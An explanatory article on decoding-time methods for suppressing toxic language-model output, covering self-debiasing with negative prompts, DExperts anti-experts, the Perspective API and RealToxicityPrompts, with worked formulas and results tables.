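# Suppressing toxic language model output with anti-experts and negative prompts

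## How a language model chooses the next word and how toxic output is measured

Decoding-time detoxification methods keep a language model from writing abusive text by changing how it picks each word, without altering the model itself. A language model continues whatever text it receives, and models trained on large crawls of the web reproduce the insults and slurs in them, even without a hostile user. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, write 25 continuations for each of about 77,000 harmless sentence openings. For 48% of the openings, at least one continuation was toxic.

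One way to reduce toxic output is to predict the next word twice, once as usual and once for an unwanted text, and then lower the scores of words that are likely in the second prediction. The second prediction can come from the same model, given a negative prompt that elicits unwanted text, or from an anti-expert, a separate model trained on such text.

### From scores to words

Language models work in tokens, which are whole words or frequent fragments of words. At each step the model reads the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

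p(token) = exp(logit of the token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, since a number added to all the logits cancels out in the division. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so plain sampling has a small chance at every step of drawing one that makes no sense, and these chances add up over a paragraph. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) names this "unreliable tail" of improbable tokens as a likely reason why sampled text can turn incoherent. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) points out that the model saw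 no such mistakes in training, so one bad word also harms the text that follows.

Truncation removes the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens (ten, in the story-generation work). Nucleus sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. This set can range from one token to about a thousand, and it is smaller when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens. Many of the toxicity experiments use p = 0.9.

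Subtraction happens before the draw, on the logits or on the logarithms of the probabilities. Either way it amounts to dividing probabilities, because log a − log b = log(a/b). Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "friend" and "fool", with invented numbers:

| Token | Ordinary prediction | Prediction for an unwanted text | Difference of logarithms | Ratio | Rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
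| friend | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 0.86 |
| fool | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.69 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

The insult drops from 40% to 14%, and nobody had to put it on a list.

Division alone is too crude to use, because where the two predictions agree, every ratio is 1 and every token in the vocabulary, including nonsense, becomes equally likely. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by using a ratio only to scale the probability given by the base model, which is the model whose output the method steers. Before scaling, it removes the tokens the base model ranks lowest, so that a high ratio cannot bring them back.

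Five other methods serve as comparisons in the experiments, and they step in at different points of the process:

- A word filter sets to zero the probability of any token that would complete a word on a blocklist.
- DAPT, or domain-adaptive pretraining, continues the model's training on clean text, which for Gehman and colleagues meant about 150,000 web documents with very low toxicity scores.
- PPLM (plug-and-play language models) uses the gradients of a toxicity classifier to shift the model's internal activations at each step, at a cost of 14 seconds per continuation against 0.2 for plain GPT-2.
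- GeDi (generative discriminators) reweights each candidate token by the probability that it belongs to a non-toxic text, which a second, class-conditional language model supplies through Bayes' rule.
- Filtering of finished texts means writing several continuations and keeping the least toxic; Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, allowed up to four, and stopped early if a classifier scored one below 0.01.

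### Counting toxic continuations

Almost all of this work measures toxicity with the Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. The API takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, where toxicity means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. It also scores narrower attributes such as threats, profanity and attacks on identity. By convention, a text counts as toxic when its toxicity score is above 0.5.

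The standard test dataset is RealToxicityPrompts. To build it, Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to score sentences from a large collection of English web pages, then drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. This gave far more toxic sentences than a random draw would. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about twelve tokens long, as the prompt. Of these prompts, 21,744 counted as toxic and 77,272 as non-toxic. A model being tested writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores every continuation without the prompt.

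Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5. GPT-2's average maximum toxicity was 0.51 on non-toxic prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones, and its toxicity probability was 0.48 on non-toxic prompts and 0.88 on toxic ones.

Both figures describe the worst of many attempts, so they look far more alarming than the rate at which a single reader would meet toxic text. If each continuation had an independent 2.6% chance of being toxic, the same for every prompt, at least one in 25 would be toxic 48% of the time. (Real prompts differ widely in risk, so this is only a feel for the scale.)

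A smaller "challenging" subset contains the 1,225 prompts for which all five unmodified models that Gehman and colleagues tested, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prompts are toxic themselves. Others look innocent but end in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested on this subset and generated one continuation per prompt. Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 randomly chosen non-toxic prompts, so percentages from the two experiments can't be compared.

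### Fluency and diversity

A model that only repeated the word "the" would pass a toxicity test, so the experiments also measure how steering affects the text. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token in a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

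Liu and colleagues computed the perplexity of the steered model's texts under a larger model, GPT-2 XL. A high value suggests odd or broken sentences. A low value is harder to interpret, because dull and repetitive text is also very predictable. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* found that text from top-k sampling, or from rules that always seek the most likely text, is more probable than what people write. The best perplexity is therefore that of human text, not the lowest.

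Schick and colleagues instead measured how well the steered model predicts text that people wrote, using a set of Wikipedia articles called Wikitext-2. This shows whether the method has made the model worse at predicting ordinary language, but it does not directly measure the quality of the model's own sentences. It also fails for any method that forbids tokens outright, because perplexity becomes infinite if a single correct next token has probability zero. This is why their results list no perplexity for the word filter. On held-out web text, Gehman and colleagues found that perplexity rose only slightly, from 18.04 for GPT-2 to 18.57 after DAPT. But that is an average over a whole corpus, and a heavy loss on a rare kind of text would barely change it.

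Liu and colleagues measured diversity by counting the distinct n-grams (runs of n words) in a text and dividing by its length. "The cat and the dog" has five words, four of them distinct, which gives 0.8 for single words. They calculated this for runs of one, two and three words and averaged the results over the 25 continuations of each prompt. A method that avoids toxicity by repeating a few safe phrases would score low on this measure.

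### How far to trust Perspective

Perspective tends to react to swearwords, slurs and the names of minority groups regardless of how the sentence uses them, and it misses hostility expressed in polite words. Gehman and colleagues knew this and ran a small check in which three of them rated 100 texts by GPT-2. Their ratings correlated with the Perspective scores at 0.65, compared with 0.83 for 100 documents written by people. The sample is tiny and the raters were the researchers, but a weaker correlation for GPT-2's texts is plausible because the classifier learned from online comments, which differ from a language model's output. The test format adds to the problem, because stopping after 20 tokens can cut a harmless word down to a rude one, as Welbl and colleagues noticed.

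Schick and colleagues paid raters to judge 100 continuations by GPT-2 XL, and these raters also flagged unwanted qualities less often than the Perspective classifier did. Averaged over six attributes, the rates were 25.2% for the raters and 43.8% for Perspective.

Researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic, and Welbl and colleagues add that a score of 0.7 therefore means greater certainty than 0.5, not worse abuse. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic, a mixture that no real corpus resembles. If the scores are correct probabilities for an even mixture, then in a collection where one text in twenty is toxic, a text scoring 0.5 has a 5% chance of being toxic, and one scoring 0.9 has a chance of about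 32%.

After successful detoxification, many of the continuations that still score as toxic are false alarms. Welbl and colleagues had people rate high-scoring continuations from strongly detoxified models, and most were judged harmless. For one model, trained on heavily filtered text, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Across methods, however, the average human rating fell roughly in step with the average Perspective score. Large differences between methods are therefore probably real, but a further drop from an already low score may not reflect any reduction in toxicity.

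The scores have also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the classifier, without announcing every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring old texts. In February 2023, only 11,676 of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts still counted as toxic, down from 21,744. They report a 49% reduction, but their counts give 46%. They also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place even though its outputs were the same.

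The scores of detoxification methods changed as well. The average maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method only months old at the time, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on identical texts. That drop is about as large as DAPT's advantage over plain GPT-2 in the experiment by Liu and colleagues (0.428 against 0.527). DExperts, GeDi and PPLM mostly kept their relative positions. Comparisons are fairly reliable when one team scores all the texts at one time, but a figure copied from an older paper into a new table can be badly misleading.

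The evaluation can also be circular. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Perspective labels training data and then scores the models trained on it. This applies to DAPT, which uses Perspective to select its clean documents. Hartmann and colleagues also include DExperts, but that is only half right, because Liu and colleagues trained its anti-expert on comments that people had labelled. Those comments came from a competition run by Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, so the training labels and the scores still reflect much the same idea of toxicity.

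Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service, will close after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for new access in February and will not directly help users move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, but the archive cannot be used to score new continuations. They also find no ready replacement. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and inherits its notion of toxicity, and OpenAI's moderation service can change without a change of name, as Perspective did. From 2027 on, anyone who wants to compare a new method with older ones will have to run the old models again and score all the outputs with a different tool.

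## Self-debiasing with a written description of the unwanted text

Self-debiasing, which Schick and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the base model for both the ordinary prediction and the prediction of unwanted text. To get the second, it puts a description of the unwanted text, such as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", before the text so far. The method needs no word list or training data and doesn't change the model's parameters. It works only if the model has learned from its training text what such descriptions refer to, so Schick and colleagues tested that first.

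### Self-diagnosis

They call this ability self-diagnosis. The test puts a finished text in quotation marks, adds a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" and ends with the word "Answer:". The model then gives its probabilities for the next word, and the estimate uses two of them:

p(attribute | text) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If "Yes" gets 6% and "No" gets 2%, the estimate is 75%. The estimate excludes the other 92%, which is spread over the rest of the vocabulary.

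Schick and colleagues tested six attributes that Perspective scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and identity attacks. They took most of the descriptions almost unchanged from Perspective's documentation. For each attribute, they collected the 10,000 GPT-2-generated texts with the highest Perspective scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and counted an answer as correct if it matched Perspective's label.

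Accuracy rose steeply with model size. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7%. The largest model in the test, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 (a family of models that learn by filling gaps in text), reached 87.3%.

These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because texts from the two ends of the scale are easier to tell apart than borderline ones. They also measure agreement with Perspective, even where Perspective is wrong. The results depended on wording. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" severely reduced almost every model's performance. When the question asked only about "toxic language", without describing it, the smaller models fell to chance while the larger ones still did reasonably well.

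Self-diagnosis checks a text only after the model has written it. A developer could generate many texts and discard the bad ones, but this is wasteful and fails if all of them are bad. Self-debiasing applies the same knowledge as the model generates each word.

### The algorithm

At each step the model makes its ordinary prediction from the text so far. It makes the other from a negative prompt, which consists of "The following text contains", the description, a colon and the same text. The algorithm then compares the two probabilities of each possible next word:

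Δ(word) = p(word | text) − p(word | negative prompt)

A negative Δ means that the description has made the word more likely, and the algorithm treats such a word as unwanted. It multiplies the ordinary probability of every word by a scaling factor and then rescales the results to sum to 1:

factor = 1 if Δ ≥ 0
factor = e^(λΔ) if Δ < 0

The decay constant λ (lambda) controls the strength of the penalty. Suppose a word has a probability of 2% in the ordinary prediction and 5% under the negative prompt, so Δ is −0.03. The word keeps 74% of its ordinary probability before rescaling with λ = 10, 22% with λ = 50, and 5% with λ = 100.

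Giving every word with a negative Δ a probability of zero would be simpler, but it would make perplexity useless as a measure, as the word filter does. Even the exponential version sometimes produced factors so small that the computer rounded the probability to zero. Schick and colleagues therefore set a floor of 0.01 on the factor, so no word loses more than 99% of its probability before rescaling. With λ = 100, a word reaches the floor once the negative prompt raises its probability by about 4.6 percentage points.

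To suppress several attributes at once, the model makes a separate prediction for each description, and the algorithm uses each word's lowest Δ. The penalty for a word therefore comes from the description that raises its probability most.

Because Δ is a difference and not a ratio, the penalty is mild for rare words and for words that the text has already made almost certain, though one might want it to be strong in both cases. If a description raises a slur's probability fiftyfold, from 0.01% to 0.5%, Δ is only −0.0049, and even λ = 100 leaves the slur with 61% of its original probability. If the ordinary prediction gives an insult a probability of 98%, the negative prompt can raise it by at most two percentage points, so with λ = 100 the insult still has a probability of at least 87% after rescaling.

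### Results on toxic prompts

Schick and colleagues tested the method with GPT2-XL on the 1,225 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, suppressing all six attributes together. They used beam search, which here keeps track of the three most likely continuations instead of drawing words at random. In the table, the average rate is the share of continuations that Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher for an attribute, averaged over the six. Perplexity is measured on Wikitext-2.

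| Method | Toxicity | Average rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, unsteered | 61.1% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Word filter | 44.5% | 27.2% | – |
| Word filter and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 36.5% | 22.2% | – |
| DAPT | 51.5% | 32.8% | 18.8 |
| DAPT and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 40.8% | 25.0% | 18.9 |

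With λ = 10, the average rate fell by about a quarter and perplexity barely rose. With λ = 100, the rate fell by more than half, but perplexity rose by 22%. A filter that banned 403 words reduced the rate about as much as λ = 10 did, but it also blocked those words where they were harmless. Adding self-debiasing to either of the other methods lowered the rates further, so the methods suppress partly different texts.

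The comparison with DAPT is less reliable. Schick and colleagues continued the model's training on only 10,000 clean documents, far fewer than Gehman and colleagues had used. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) reports a different ranking on the same prompts, with DAPT on the least toxic 2% or 5% of a corpus reducing toxicity more than self-debiasing did. DAPT's ranking seems to depend a good deal on how a team implements it.

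Some continuations didn't change at all. One prompt quotes a police report and breaks off in the middle of a threat to a mother. GPT2-XL continued with the same death threat three times, and its output with λ = 10 was identical. This is probably because, once a text has started to repeat a threat, the next word is nearly certain with or without the description, so the formula has hardly any difference to penalise.

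The paid raters who judged 100 of GPT2-XL's ordinary continuations also judged self-debiased ones for the same prompts. With λ = 100, the average rate of unwanted attributes fell by about half, from 25.2% to 12.7%. Perspective's rate for the same texts fell by a similar proportion. This is the paper's best evidence that the improvement isn't just an artifact of Perspective's scoring.

The raters found no loss of quality either. They judged 87.0% of the self-debiased continuations fluent and 91.0% coherent, compared with 83.3% and 86.3% of the ordinary ones. These results are evidence against a large loss of quality, but with only 100 texts and modest agreement between raters, gains of this size don't show that the method improves writing.

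The rise in perplexity is compatible with this. Perplexity gets worse whenever the algorithm penalises a harmless word in a Wikipedia article, but when the model writes its own text, it can use a different word, and a reader won't notice the one it avoided.

### How much the description matters

Schick and colleagues found that full descriptions work better than bare keywords such as "rude", "racist" and "violent". Keywords with λ = 100 lowered the average rate to 22.3%, while descriptions with λ = 50 lowered it to 20.8%. This suggests that the model uses the content of the descriptions, but it doesn't show how much of the effect depends on it.

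Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023), in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, tested this by running self-debiasing on GPT-2 Large with λ = 100 and about 1,200 of the challenging prompts, varying only the descriptions. In one run they replaced each description with its opposite, so that the algorithm would suppress "polite, respectful, or reasonable language". If the method worked as intended, this should have made the output worse.

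| Description in the negative prompt | Average rate |
|---|---|
| None (no self-debiasing) | 22.2% |
| Original | 9.7% |
| Opposite | 13.0% |
| Random letters | 15.8% |
| Blank | 19.0% |

Subtracting polite language reduced the output's toxicity about three quarters as much as subtracting rude language did. Subtracting random letters reduced it about half as much as subtracting rude language.

Two things probably contribute. GPT-2 may barely distinguish "respectful" from "disrespectful", since both relate to how people treat each other. The formula could explain why random letters have an effect. Any change to the prompt shifts the probabilities a little, and since the penalty depends on absolute differences, shifts in the most likely words matter most. With λ = 100, a word that happens to gain five percentage points is almost ruled out. The most likely next words after the challenging prompts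 are often toxic, so penalizing them for any reason would make the text less toxic. Morabito and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The original descriptions still did best by a clear margin, so their meaning matters. But the model's understanding of toxicity can't explain the whole fall from 39.4% to 17.6% that Schick and colleagues report at the same setting. They didn't test a meaningless prompt of similar length, which would be a fair baseline for a negative prompt.

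Morabito and colleagues repeated the test on 1,200 prompts drawn at random from RealToxicityPrompts. The ordinary model's average rate of toxic texts was 0.25%, or three texts, and self-debiasing lowered it to 0.04%. They write that the method passes this test but list it as failing in their summary table. The result means little because there were so few toxic texts.

### Stereotypes

Perspective has no score for sexism or for prejudice about age or disability. To cover these, Schick and colleagues used CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of sentence pairs that differ in a few words, with one sentence more stereotypical than the other. The score is the share of pairs for which a model assigns a higher likelihood to the more stereotypical sentence, and 50% is ideal. They tested two sizes of BERT and the related RoBERTa, which predict missing words inside a sentence. They now began the negative prompt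 with "The following text discriminates against people because of their", followed by the type of bias, and set λ to 50.

The overall score fell from 60.5% to 56.8% for the smaller BERT, from 59.7% to 56.4% for the larger one and from 65.5% to 58.8% for RoBERTa, but the results varied a lot by category. The sexual orientation score got worse in all three models, rising from 67.9% to 77.4% in the smaller BERT. That model also got worse on disability (61.7% to 66.7%) and very slightly on occupation, and the larger BERT got worse on age.

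Schick and colleagues trace the failure on sexual orientation to pairs in which both sentences are hostile, such as one saying that you can't trust gay men and the other saying the same of straight men. Both sentences discriminate by sexual orientation, so the negative prompt can make both more likely, and self-debiasing won't necessarily reduce the probability of the stereotypical sentence more than that of the other. Some categories also contain only a few dozen pairs, so a handful of sentences can move a score by several points.

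Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared self-debiasing with four other methods on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a similar dataset. They judged it the strongest of the five, mainly because it was the most consistent. It lowered the scores for gender, race and religion in both BERT and GPT-2, while each of the other methods made at least one of them worse. The reductions were small. On StereoSet, self-debiasing lowered GPT-2's gender score from 62.7% to 60.8%, while SentenceDebias, one of the other methods, lowered it to 56.1%. But SentenceDebias raised GPT-2's perplexity from 30.2 to 65.5, whereas self-debiasing raised it only to 31.9.

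Meade and colleagues warn that a method can appear to remove bias on such scores when it has only damaged the model, because a model that picked sentences at random would get a perfect 50%. StereoSet checks for this with a language modelling score, the share of cases in which a model ranks a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", a working model should rank "soft" or "determined" above "fish".

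Self-debiasing failed this check badly in a later test on larger models. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline for its own method. On a medium-sized GPT-2, the language modelling score fell by one to four points. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, it fell by 40 points in the gender test, from 95.8% to about 56%, which is close to guessing. On Mistral 7B, it fell by 29 to 39 points, and the stereotype score for religion also got worse.

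This could mean that self-debiasing harms newer models, but a fault in the setup seems at least as likely. The same Llama model lost only 2.5 points in the race test, and it's hard to see why changing one word in the negative prompt would make such a difference. Xu and colleagues also built their baselines on Meade and colleagues' code, which was written for older models, and they had their own method to promote. The result is more a reason to check self-debiasing carefully on a new model before using it than a basis for judging the method as a whole.

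### Subtracting bad text or asking for good text

Self-debiasing uses a description of the unwanted text to suppress it, instead of putting a sentence like "The following text is not racist" in front of the prompt. Schick and colleagues give two main reasons for this choice. Language models often fail to understand negation, and even a model that understands it will take the sentence as a hint about the topic, since there would be little reason to say that a text isn't racist unless it had something to do with race or might cause offence. A sentence like "the sun is shining" becomes unlikely after such an opening, so the request changes the probability of every word. Self-debiasing penalises only the words that the description makes more likely, and the relative odds of any two unpenalised words stay the same.

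The point about negation was based on models from 2020 and earlier, but it still holds to a surprising degree. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", counting only cases in which the model had answered the ordinary question correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. The rest of the time, they repeated the original answer. Across the eight models, the repetition rate ranged from 37% to 71%, and it was higher when models were more confident of the original answer.

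People rarely ask questions like these, so the failure rate for an ordinary instruction such as "don't insult anyone" could be much lower. Training also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that larger models were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones until developers trained them to follow instructions. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models with public weights contain components that handle negation correctly, but attention in the late layers overrides them with simple shortcuts. Switching off the parts responsible greatly improved the answers. It therefore seems that developers could train this weakness away.

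*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) provides the closest measurement of the second reason, that mentioning unwanted text can make a model more likely to produce it. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word had been unlikely to begin with, and in 44% when its original probability was at least 80%. In 27% of the failures, the instruction had made the word more likely. So the effect that Schick and colleagues describe does occur, but most failures happen because the instruction lowers the word's probability too little.

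Self-debiasing also fails this way when an unwanted word is nearly certain. Rana's experiment doesn't include subtraction, so it can't show which method fails more often.

Similarly, *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) reports that asking an image generator for a scientist who is not wearing glasses often produces one with glasses, sometimes more often than a prompt that doesn't mention glasses. The usual remedy is also to put the unwanted thing in a separate negative prompt and subtract the model's prediction for that prompt.

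Schick and colleagues leave out a third option, asking for good text without using "not". Morabito and colleagues tried this by placing "Be positive, polite, respectful" and a few similar words before each challenging prompt. With a version of GPT-3, the average rate fell from 11.9% to 7.2%, and asking for the opposite raised it to 32.6%, so the model was clearly responding to the meaning of the request. GPT-2 failed the same reversal test, so subtraction was the more sensible choice in 2021, when the models at hand were GPT-2 and T5. For models that follow instructions, poor handling of negation is no longer a sufficient reason to prefer subtraction.

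Giving a model a direct instruction has its own problems, as work on social bias shows. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that telling chat models to avoid bias improves their scores largely because the models evade the question. Despite its name, *Self-Debias* (2026) describes a different method, which retrains the model. The paper also reports that asking an ordinary Llama 3.1 chat model to correct its own answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks by 9.5 points. In both cases the request affected much more than the biased words, as Schick and colleagues would have predicted.

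Their remaining argument, that subtraction disturbs less, is true of the formula, but subtraction protects only words whose probability the negative prompt doesn't raise, and any prompt will raise the probability of some harmless words by accident. The increase in perplexity from 17.5 to 21.4 shows that this happens often enough to matter, and the effect of random letters in the test by Morabito and colleagues also suggests this.

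### Costs, and what users can choose

Schick and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is often too aggressive with harmless words. This is partly because it evaluates each word using only the text before it, so a word can look like the start of an insult but turn out to be harmless once the sentence is complete. Beam search helps a little because it compares several continuations before choosing one.

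Each added description requires more computation, because it needs its own prediction at every word. Suppressing six attributes takes seven predictions per word instead of one. The descriptions also take up part of the model's context window, which mattered for GPT-2, with its limit of 1,024 tokens, but matters much less for current models.

Self-debiasing changes only the model's output probabilities, so, as Meade and colleagues point out, it doesn't help a developer who adapts the model to another task, such as sorting job applications. It also needs the probabilities of all possible next words. Morabito and colleagues couldn't run it on GPT-3 because OpenAI didn't release those probabilities.

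The person using the model can choose what to suppress by describing it in writing, whereas a trained anti-expert needs new examples and another round of training for each new kind of unwanted text. Schick and colleagues give the example of a crime writer, who could leave violence off the list and still suppress the other attributes. They would also like fact-checkers and anti-hate groups to write descriptions for the language and politics they know, so that companies don't decide alone what counts as offensive.

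This control may not be precise. In the test by Morabito and colleagues, descriptions made of random letters reduced threats from 5.8% to 3.8% of continuations. The crime writer who left violence off the list might therefore still lose some of it, at least with a high λ. Testing this would require suppressing one attribute and measuring the other five, but Schick and colleagues suppressed all six together on the toxic prompts.

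## DExperts and the trained anti-expert

DExperts (short for "decoding-time experts") replaces the written description used in self-debiasing with examples. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2021, trained one copy of GPT-2, the anti-expert, on toxic web comments and another, the expert, on harmless ones. As the base model generates text, the method adds the expert's scores for each possible next token to the base model's scores and subtracts the anti-expert's.

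### The formula

At each step, all three models read the text so far and give every token in the vocabulary a logit. If z stands for the base model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's, the probabilities of the next token are:

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

The guidance strength α sets how much the difference between the two experts' logits changes the base model's logits. With α = 0, the base model generates text as usual. A token that gets the same logit from both experts keeps its base-model logit at any α.

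The same formula can be written with probabilities. A logit is the logarithm of a token's probability plus a constant that is the same for the whole vocabulary. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025), which applies the formula to models that know too much about later events, works through the algebra. The constants cancel in the softmax, and before rescaling each token's probability becomes:

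P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

Here P, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities from the base model, the expert and the anti-expert. The formula is a version of the product of experts, which Geoffrey Hinton described in 2002. Multiplying several models' probabilities lets any one model nearly rule out a token, because one very small factor makes the whole product small. DExperts divides by the anti-expert's probability, so a token scores highest when the base model and the expert both give it a high probability and the anti-expert gives it a low one.

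Suppose the anti-expert gives an insult a probability of 6% and the expert gives it 2%. The ratio is 1/3, so with α = 2 the insult keeps one ninth of its ordinary probability before rescaling. A rarer insult with probabilities of 0.06% and 0.02% would also keep one ninth, whereas self-debiasing, which uses the difference between two probabilities, would barely change its probability. DExperts can also raise a word's score directly. If the expert gave a word 6% and the anti-expert gave it 2%, the word would become nine times as likely before rescaling.

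Ratios of tiny probabilities can be large by accident, so the order of operations matters:

1. The base model's prediction determines which tokens remain. In the experiments these are the nucleus with p = 0.9. Every other token gets a logit of minus infinity.
2. The method adds α(z⁺ − z⁻) to the logits of the remaining tokens.
3. It applies the softmax and draws a token at random, with no further truncation.

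Because truncation comes first, the experts can only reweight tokens already in the base model's nucleus and can't add a better word from outside it. When the nucleus holds a single token, steering has no effect, and when it holds only insults, the text will contain one of them.

### Training the experts

The training text came from Jigsaw's comment competition. Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators had marked it toxic, and as non-toxic only if none had. They left out the rest. This gave about 160,000 toxic comments (roughly 10 million tokens) and 1.4 million non-toxic comments (roughly 92 million tokens). Any bias in the annotators' judgements passes into the anti-expert.

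DExperts used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, as its base model. The experts and anti-experts were GPT-2 models in three sizes (124, 355 and 774 million parameters) and were trained with one pass through the comments. On a single graphics processor, the largest anti-expert took 1 hour and 37 minutes to train, and the expert of the same size took about 14 and a half hours. The smallest anti-expert took 18 minutes.

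DExperts uses α = 2. In tests of values from 1.0 to 2.2 on 1,000 prompts, toxicity and fluency traded off smoothly, so no value was obviously best. The choice of 2 reflects a judgement about how much fluency to give up for lower toxicity.

The method also works with far less data. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of experts on samples of different sizes, the smallest with 40,960 tokens, or about 650 comments. Training on that sample took about three minutes and brought the average maximum toxicity down to roughly the level of GeDi, the strongest of the earlier methods they tested. Larger samples reduced it further. A developer may therefore need only a few hundred examples to suppress a different kind of text. However, these comments came from the same competition as the full dataset, and the competition's definition of toxicity is close to Perspective's, so a few hundred examples of something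 subtler might not work as well.

### Results on harmless prompts

The main experiment used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 25 continuations for each. PPLM ran on only 1,000 prompts because it was so slow. The last column is the diversity score for three-word sequences.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
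| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, medium experts | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.84 |
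| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

With large experts, DExperts cut GPT-2's toxicity probability by three quarters but raised perplexity by 27%. DAPT had about the same perplexity as DExperts, but almost three times the toxicity probability. Assuming every continuation was equally likely to be toxic, the share of toxic continuations fell from about 2.9% with GPT-2 to 0.5% with DExperts.

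The non-toxic expert did poorly when it generated text on its own. Training a model on clean comments is therefore not enough, and most of the improvement must come from the contrast between the expert and the anti-expert. The size of these two models made little difference to toxicity. Small ones did slightly better but had higher perplexity, perhaps because a weaker model's errors in ordinary language don't fully cancel in the subtraction.

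In one published example, the prompt is about a woman who takes sexy pictures with a man and "watched him". GPT-2 continued with the man having sex with someone else in a bathroom. With α = 2, the continuation describes him playing drums with his band on a rooftop patio.

The training labels and Perspective are based on much the same idea of toxicity, so a check by human readers matters. Liu and colleagues took 120 of the prompts and paired continuations by DExperts with continuations by GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi, making 960 pairs in all. For each pair, three paid raters chose which text was less toxic, more fluent and better suited to the prompt, or said the two were equal. They picked DExperts as less toxic more often than each of the other systems. The margin over GPT-2 was 10%, and the raters judged the two equally fluent.

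The small margin is compatible with a fall of three quarters because GPT-2 seldom writes anything toxic in a single continuation of a harmless prompt, so most pairs gave the raters little to choose between. The equal fluency suggests that the rise in perplexity isn't a serious problem, at least for texts of 20 tokens. This may not hold for whole paragraphs, where small oddities can add up.

### What the non-toxic expert adds

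A developer could skip the expert and let the base model take its place, which saves most of the training time. The formula then becomes:

softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)

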